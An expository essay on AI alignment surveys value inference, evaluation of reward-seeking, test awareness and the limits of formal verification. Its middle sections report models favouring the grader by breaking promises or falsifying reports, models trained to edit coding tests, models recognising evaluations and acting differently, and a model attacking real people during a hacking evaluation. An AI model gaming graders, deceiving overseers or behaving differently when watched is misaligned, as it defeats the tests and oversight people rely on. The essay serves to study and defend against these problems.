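Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the trivial ones, so applying Occam's razor would give the wrong answer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could be designed to give the sensible explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is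 no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

An AI that knows nothing about a person's reward function can serve that person very badly. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose it must choose between two trains, and the traveller scores one at 1 and the other at −1, but the AI doesn't know which is which. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1, and any other policy risks more, up to 2.

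Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. They can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, for example that someone who pays more after seeing an irrelevant number has made a mistake. Researchers could write down such assumptions and infer the rest from data.

These assumptions may transfer poorly to neural networks, whose mistakes can differ greatly from people's. Developers also have evidence from how they trained a network and from inspecting its internals. But a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm, so finding a planner and a reward function in the network also requires assumptions about their form.

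### Agency and the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, question whether there is a fact about which systems are agents. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary between it and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging each condition, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

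One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, just as one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Similarly, one observer might say that the AI that books the fast train for every trip pursues speed, and another might say that it is stuck.

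An observer can also choose where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. If a network picks some of its actions at random, the random number generator could count as part of either. Earlier work that Abel and colleagues cite proved that the best policy can change with this choice. It is similarly unclear whether a policy that maps each situation to an action adapts, since it responds to its inputs but never changes the rule itself.

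They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, a frame-dependent claim can still be true or false. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure both. "Aligned" has a definite meaning only relative to a reference and, on this view, a frame. Two people who disagree about whether a system is aligned may have drawn its boundary in different places.

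Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between them by how well they predict or explain. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps them understand it. Assuming that Deep Blue wants to win lets people predict the result of its games even though nobody can foresee the moves. Attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing to the law of gravity. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether attributing values to it helps predict choices it has not yet made.

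### How coherent language models' preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then tried to explain the answers by giving each outcome a single utility score (*Utility Engineering*, 2025). One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. More capable models' answers also fitted a single set of scores better.

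This is evidence against the view that the answers are mostly noise, but it is weaker evidence that the scores determine what the models do. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the highest-scoring outcome only a little over 60% of the time. A model could also give consistent answers because its training text ranks outcomes consistently, without having any tendency to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

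Critics object that the questions can create preferences the model doesn't otherwise have. A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one, and its answer may depend on their order. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this by asking each question in both orders, but other features of the wording can also affect the answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values language models appeared to express were highly unstable across formats of the same questions. To test the effect of wording, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) requires each trial to be a single question in a new session, with no memory of earlier trials and no background instructions. Without that memory, the model can't repeat its earlier answers and look more consistent than it is.

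Inconsistent answers can also come from stable values combined with different beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) had AI agents analyse medical data and decide whether an exposure raised people's risk of disease. The agents all received the same data, which showed a harmful effect, but the exposure was labelled "exposure X", alcohol or a vaccine. The agents could choose which other measurements to adjust for. Adjusting for things that happened after the exposure, such as later use of medication, can hide part of the harm.

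With the original instructions, agents using the model GLM-5.2 found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs, a lower rate than for the other two exposures. The rate rose to 28% with instructions to find the total effect, and to 46% with an added explanation of which measurements came after the exposure. As the instructions became clearer, the vaccine results moved closer to those for the other two exposures.

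Both kinds of explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument fit the 12%. An agent that strongly believes vaccines are safe has reason to look for another interpretation of surprising data, but an agent that wants to avoid a conclusion critical of vaccines might choose the same analysis. The study does show that the agents' choices varied systematically with the topic, and that this variation mattered more when the instructions left more to the agent. Someone predicting what such an agent will do can use that pattern without deciding whether to call it a belief or a value.

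### Changing what the AI believes its reference wants

Another test, which doesn't require naming the AI's values, is to change what the AI believes its reference wants and see whether its choices change to match. A booking AI that is trying to please the traveller should start booking cheap trains once it believes the traveller prefers them, whereas this belief should make no difference to one that is trying to please the railway.

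*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study a common worry about reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called a *grader* scores a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two tendencies produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

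The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat the grader's preference as a fact. The documents describe what people or graders want but never show an AI acting on it, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them. The researchers could have stated the preference in the prompt instead, but a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

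Changing one belief at a time did not work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and they gave it documents about an invented European law that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns that the grader likes something may similarly infer that users like it too. The final design therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, and trains a second copy of the model with those preferences swapped. If f is some behaviour, G the grader, D the other party, and R the rate at which the model does f, then

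gap = R(G wants f, D doesn't) − R(D wants f, G doesn't).

The gap is positive when the model favours the grader, negative when it favours the other party, and zero when it favours neither.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

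They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

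A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
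| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. A second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

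The method also detected changes caused by another group's training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results avoid much of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. One could still explain the late version of o3 as wanting to displease the grader and reasoning backwards, but its behaviour would depend on the grader in the same way. Someone who only wants to know whose wishes the behaviour follows therefore doesn't have to rule this explanation out. The method requires the model to have something like beliefs that the documents can change and that affect what it does. This is a weaker assumption than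 assuming a stable reward function, and the experiment partly tests it, because a model without such beliefs should show no gap.

The absence of a gap would be hard to interpret, because it might mean either that the model gives no weight to the grader or that the documents failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use the invented facts in complicated tasks even though they could recall them when asked directly.

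Both sets of documents about honesty made the early version break its promise much less often than before, possibly as a side effect of mentioning honesty and promises so much. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The comparison also covers only the parties that the researchers chose, so another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might affect the model's behavior more than any of them.

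The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The late version was an intermediate stage without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The test also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed. Models with these different motives would look alike under a grader's supervision but could behave very differently once the supervision ended.

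### Models that recognise tests

All the behavioural evidence in this section comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may act differently in real use. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a report on this and related problems and introduced it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic had not yet released, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test.

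The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model wondered whether it was being tested. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, whether it was right, or whether it behaved differently as a result. The figure also covers only one test. If the model wonders about this just as often when working for real customers, wondering cannot help it tell tests from real use. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), separately examined how inclined models are to distinguish tests from real use, which is what the 96% figure concerns, and how well they can do it.

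Even so, the figure greatly weakens the evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. If the runs are a fair sample of real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But suppose that in 960 of the runs the model considered whether it was being tested, and that this may have kept it from misbehaving. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves without that thought, and 40 clean runs are compatible with misbehaviour in about 7% of such cases. Those 40 may also be unusual in other ways.

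The tester may not be able to tell which runs belong in the 40, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on training Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Models can also do more and more without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are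 weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Anthropic has published a figure closer to what a tester needs. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge examined readings of the model's internal activity and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The post distinguishes awareness of tests from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. A model with evaluation invariance would not be a problem for testers even if it recognised every test.

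Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A belief that nothing was real therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour.

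Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because the model may only be trying to pass the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about newer models that behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement might come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

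An experiment like the one on o3 could help settle such disputes. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of task appears only in tests, and another to believe that it appears only in real use, then give both copies the task. Any difference in behaviour would be a direct estimate of the belief's effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other tendencies that awareness of tests would normally hide. They also warn that a more capable model might notice the change to its beliefs and suppress the behaviour the experiment was meant to reveal.

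## What undecidability and computational hardness rule out

Even after settling every question about an AI's beliefs and values and writing the reference as a program, we may still be unable to check whether the AI matches it. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use even when the target is fixed, citing several theorems. Each theorem covers a particular class of systems, so it applies to real AI systems only if they belong to that class.

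### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The mathematician H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that for many properties, no program can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has the property. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have it and others lack it.

"Behaves as this reference does" is such a property. If two programs always give the same answers, either both match the reference or neither does. The reference matches itself, and a program that always gives a different answer does not match it. By contrast, a checker can easily decide some properties of a program's text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, 2026).

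The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Take any program M and any input i, and write a booking program B that works as follows:

1. When a traveller asks for a train, B first runs M on i and discards the result.
2. B then runs the reference booking program and returns its answer.

B always gives the reference's answer, after a delay, if M stops on i, and never books anything if M runs forever. A verifier that could always tell whether B matches the reference could therefore always tell whether M stops on i, which Turing proved impossible.

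*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct version, in which an AI contains a copy of its verifier. The AI runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verdict is wrong either way.

Rice's theorem allows a sound verifier that fails to certify some good programs. For example, a verifier that certifies only exact copies of the reference is never wrong, but it has little use. Better verifiers certify more programs, but no sound verifier can certify every program that matches the reference. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* reaches a similar limit from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: for any formal theory rich enough to reason about arbitrary programs, there are safe systems that the theory cannot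 prove safe.

### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose requiring every AI to reach a final state after a finite number of steps, and argue that this makes its alignment decidable. This holds only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a booking program could number its requests and, on request n, run a program M on input i for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the booking program books the wrong train. Otherwise, it books the reference's choice. It answers every request, but it always matches the reference only if M never stops on i, so no verifier can decide for every M whether the booking program is aligned.

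Their worked example does limit the inputs. If each input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L of them. Deployed language models also have bounded inputs, because each can read only a limited amount of text at once. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore excludes models with a fixed limit on text length and finite numerical precision from the undecidability result.

Trying every input is still infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Verifying such systems in practice depends on whether a much faster method exists.

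### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

There is probably no method that is always fast at verifying the networks that existing verifiers handle. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network violate a simple condition on its output. A violation is quick to check once found, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

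A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem *3-SAT* gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each with three ways to meet it, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to determine whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. A ReLU network can encode this, with one input between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for each variable:

- For the condition above, it computes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false.
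- For each input x, it computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
- If there are m conditions, C is the sum of the first kind of number and D the sum of the second, its output is ReLU(C − (m − 1) − mD).

If some choice of values meets every condition, then C = m and D = 0, so the output is 1. If no choice does, the output is 0 everywhere, including for inputs between 0 and 1. If the reference is a network that always outputs 0 and the tolerance is 0.5, proving that the two networks stay within the tolerance means proving that no choice of values meets every condition. The claims that ReluDiff and similar tools verify are therefore hard to prove in the worst case, even when the reference is trivial.

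*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that verification is hard even for networks with two layers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that small random changes to a network's weights do not remove this difficulty, as they might if only contrived networks were hard. Such changes do help the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method that is slow only on rare, carefully built problems.

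### Transformers that can count

Language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text use information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind, *unique-hard-attention transformers*, which read a text of any length and accept or reject it. Each position copies information from the single position with the highest score, whereas in ordinary language models it takes a weighted mixture from many.

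They prove that determining whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether two of them accept exactly the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The second result directly concerns comparing an AI with a reference.

The proof relies on how high a small transformer can count. One of its building blocks accepts only texts made of numbered blocks, such as

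0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

At each # sign, the transformer attends to the previous # sign and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four digits the text must have 16 blocks, and with n digits it must have 2^n. The full construction joins many such rows end to end, and the transformer compares each block with the block that has the same number in the previous row. This lets it check every step of a computation that uses 2^n memory cells. That computation can itself be a counter, so the shortest text the transformer accepts can have more than 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, this is more than 10^308 symbols, although the transformer's size grows only moderately with n.

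The result for ReLU networks rules out a fast general method only if P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, differs from NP. The result for transformers does not depend on this assumption, because computer scientists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no fast general method.

But the hard cases depend on texts far longer than any real model can read. If texts have a practical length limit, anyone who finds one on which two models differ can confirm the difference by running both, so the problem is back in NP. The theorem also does not cover the kind of attention that ordinary language models use. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave that for later work, and suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot count so high and may be easier to verify.

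### Finite tests and tiny error rates

Agarwal combines the results for ReLU networks and arbitrary programs with a second theorem, about finite observations. Agarwal argues that together they rule out a verifier that is sound, certifies every aligned system and always finishes in a reasonable time.

The second theorem's main example is a program that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if x is greater than a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only when x is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A tester who tries no number in that range cannot tell them apart, so they must reject both or risk certifying the misaligned one.

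This proof assumes that the verifier sees only the program's answers. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. A verifier limited to queries could still try x = 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Tools like ReluDiff read a network's weights and cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on each. Agarwal argues that the second theorem would hold even if P and NP were equal, but if they were equal, a fast and exact method that reads the weights would exist for ReLU networks.

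Agarwal's own experiment also shows the difference. A simple sound method certified a network with 32 ReLUs on regions covering up to 49% of the area of interest, which contains infinitely many inputs. The method failed at 64% and above because its bounds are loose; exact verifiers can handle much larger networks. The theorem does apply to customers who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies.

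*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) considers policies that take m yes-or-no inputs and can compute any logical formula on them. If a policy acts safely exactly when a certain formula is true, it is perfectly safe only if that formula is true for every combination of inputs. Checking this is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no counterexample exists. The same holds if people tolerate an error rate below 2^−m, because a single unsafe combination already produces an error rate of 2^−m.

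The theorem's hard region includes a tolerance of one error in a billion only for policies with at most 29 inputs, because 2^−m is below one in a billion for 30 or more. Policies that small have at most 537 million input combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. This contradicts Yao's claim that such a tolerance, of the kind people demand in aviation, falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. For a larger policy, about three billion random trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Such testing is expensive, and it works only if the trials resemble real use and the AI does not recognise them as tests, but these limits do not come from computational hardness.

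### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not determine how slow verification has to be, so researchers often relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* for more precise estimates. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) describes it as the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps.

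The conjecture is false. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof that month. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), after one of its internal models found the core algorithm with no human input.

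Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer established. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives one such bound for deciding whether a ReLU network can ever produce a positive output. For a network with ℓ layers and d inputs whose description takes N bits, the known algorithm takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, with a constant added to the exponent. With four layers and five inputs, the exponent is at least 15, so doubling N can multiply the time by more than 30,000. The paper proved that, if the hypothesis held, no algorithm could have an exponent that grows substantially more slowly than (ℓ + d)². Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, the proof no longer rules out a much faster algorithm, though the refutation does not itself provide one.

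The NP-completeness of verification is unaffected, because its proof only translates one problem into another and doesn't depend on how long either takes to solve. P versus NP also remains open. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables would be faster than the old conjecture allows but still far too slow, since a problem with a million variables would need 2^1,000 steps, or about 10^301.

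Even a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT may not help much with verifying networks. A verifier can already check a network with m ReLUs by going through all 2^m combinations of on and off. Translating the network into 3-SAT also requires variables for the arithmetic on each weight, and a layer of m neurons fully connected to the m neurons before it has m² weights. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps would take 2^m steps on m² variables, which is no better than checking every combination. The results of Rice and of Bergsträßer and colleagues do not depend on the hypothesis.

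### Choosing systems that can be verified

Großmann accepts that these theorems concern the worst case, but argues that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. Yao adds that a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the situations its overseers had missed.

These replies conflate two kinds of worst case. One is the worst input for a given AI, which a proof about that AI can cover. The other is the AI that is hardest to verify, which is the case hardness theorems address. Developers only need a method that works for the AI they intend to use, rather than for every possible AI, and they can choose a design with verification in mind.

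A malicious developer, or an AI that builds other AIs, might deliberately build a system that is hard to verify. Yao describes a policy whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. This policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it, but a version that misbehaved only on one secret phrase would be very hard to catch. People can still protect themselves by refusing any system that comes without a proof that it is harmless, though they will then also refuse some harmless systems.

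Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts already verified to have a desired property, using only operations that preserve it. For example, a layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite stack of layers. With a few such parts and operations, developers can build infinitely many systems that have the property, without needing a test for arbitrary programs.

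They also propose a filter. A *judge* program checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any output it rejects with a fallback it accepts. For the booking AI, the judge could reject any ticket above €100, with "book nothing and ask the traveller" as the fallback. No ticket above €100 can then get through, whatever network produced the request. The filter requires a network that always finishes, an acceptable fallback for every input and, above all, a judge that can recognise a bad output. That last requirement can be hard to meet. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues, who identify settings in which filtering a language model's outputs is computationally intractable.

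Filtering single outputs is also not enough for an agent that acts repeatedly. A judge could approve each of 100 ticket bookings at €100, and the AI would have spent €10,000. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model placed in a loop may never stop, even if each of its replies does. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, which limits what the system can do. The judge would then need to assess complete sequences of actions, and there are vastly more of these than single actions.

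### Requiring a proof with each change

An AI that modifies itself could leave the set of verified designs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes accepting a modification only if it comes with a proof that it preserves the required property. This setup has three parts: the AI itself, a proposer that suggests a change and a proof, and a *gate* that checks the proof. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. The gate can be small, since checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

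Amin built an example with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. The policy requires every change to be a *conservative extension*, which adds new behaviour without altering what existing programs do. In the original language, (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 is not an operation. One proposal made a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It came with a proof in Lean, and the gate accepted it. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. Because this would change (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, no valid proof exists, and the gate refused it.

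This avoids Rice's theorem because the gate only checks whether a particular proof is valid, not whether an arbitrary change is safe. Amin's system can even change the gate's policy, subject to another gate one level up. Trust in the highest gate still has to come from outside the system, because Löb's theorem implies that a system can't prove that its own proof rules are reliable.

The method is far from covering the training of a language model. A rule in an interpreter has a definite meaning that a proof can use, while a training step slightly changes billions of weights at once, and existing verifiers handle only far smaller networks. Some changes may also have no proof of manageable length. If NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some ReLU networks satisfy their specification but have only extremely long proofs of this.

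### When machines write the proofs

Amin's proposal has become more practical because language models can now write formal proofs. Finding proofs used to take experts a lot of time, which limited formal verification to a few critical programs. If proofs are quick to produce, developers can require one for every change to their software. An untrusted AI can write the proofs, because an invalid proof will fail the check.

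A valid proof can still rest on an assumption that often fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes Lean-checked certificates for systems built around language models. One kind concerns how sensitive the system's numerical summary of a text is to small edits. Its theorem is correct but applies only when a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries written to cause trouble, so the certificate guarantees nothing for the remaining queries.

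The statement may also fail to express what people wanted. Amin's policy protects the results of existing programs but leaves open what new expressions should mean. A change that made (2 3 4) give 9, by adding the numbers, would be just as conservative as the one that gives 24. Only a person who wanted multiplication could say it was wrong. Demski found the same kind of gap between an AI's description of its results and the statements it had proved in Lean, and a proof checker cannot detect these gaps.

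For AI systems that act in the world, the statement also has to describe the world. Großmann discusses *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. A proof that the booking AI never makes the traveller miss a meeting would depend on a model of train delays. If the model left out strikes, the proof would still be valid, but the traveller could miss the meeting.

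Making proofs easier to find therefore shifts the work to writing and checking the statements to be proved. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can at least read it, and they can test it on systems with known faults. For example, if the AI that books trains to earn the railway's commission satisfies the formal definition of "serves the traveller", the definition is wrong. Machines can help by searching for other systems that satisfy the definition, but a person still has to recognise when one of them isn't what the traveller wanted.
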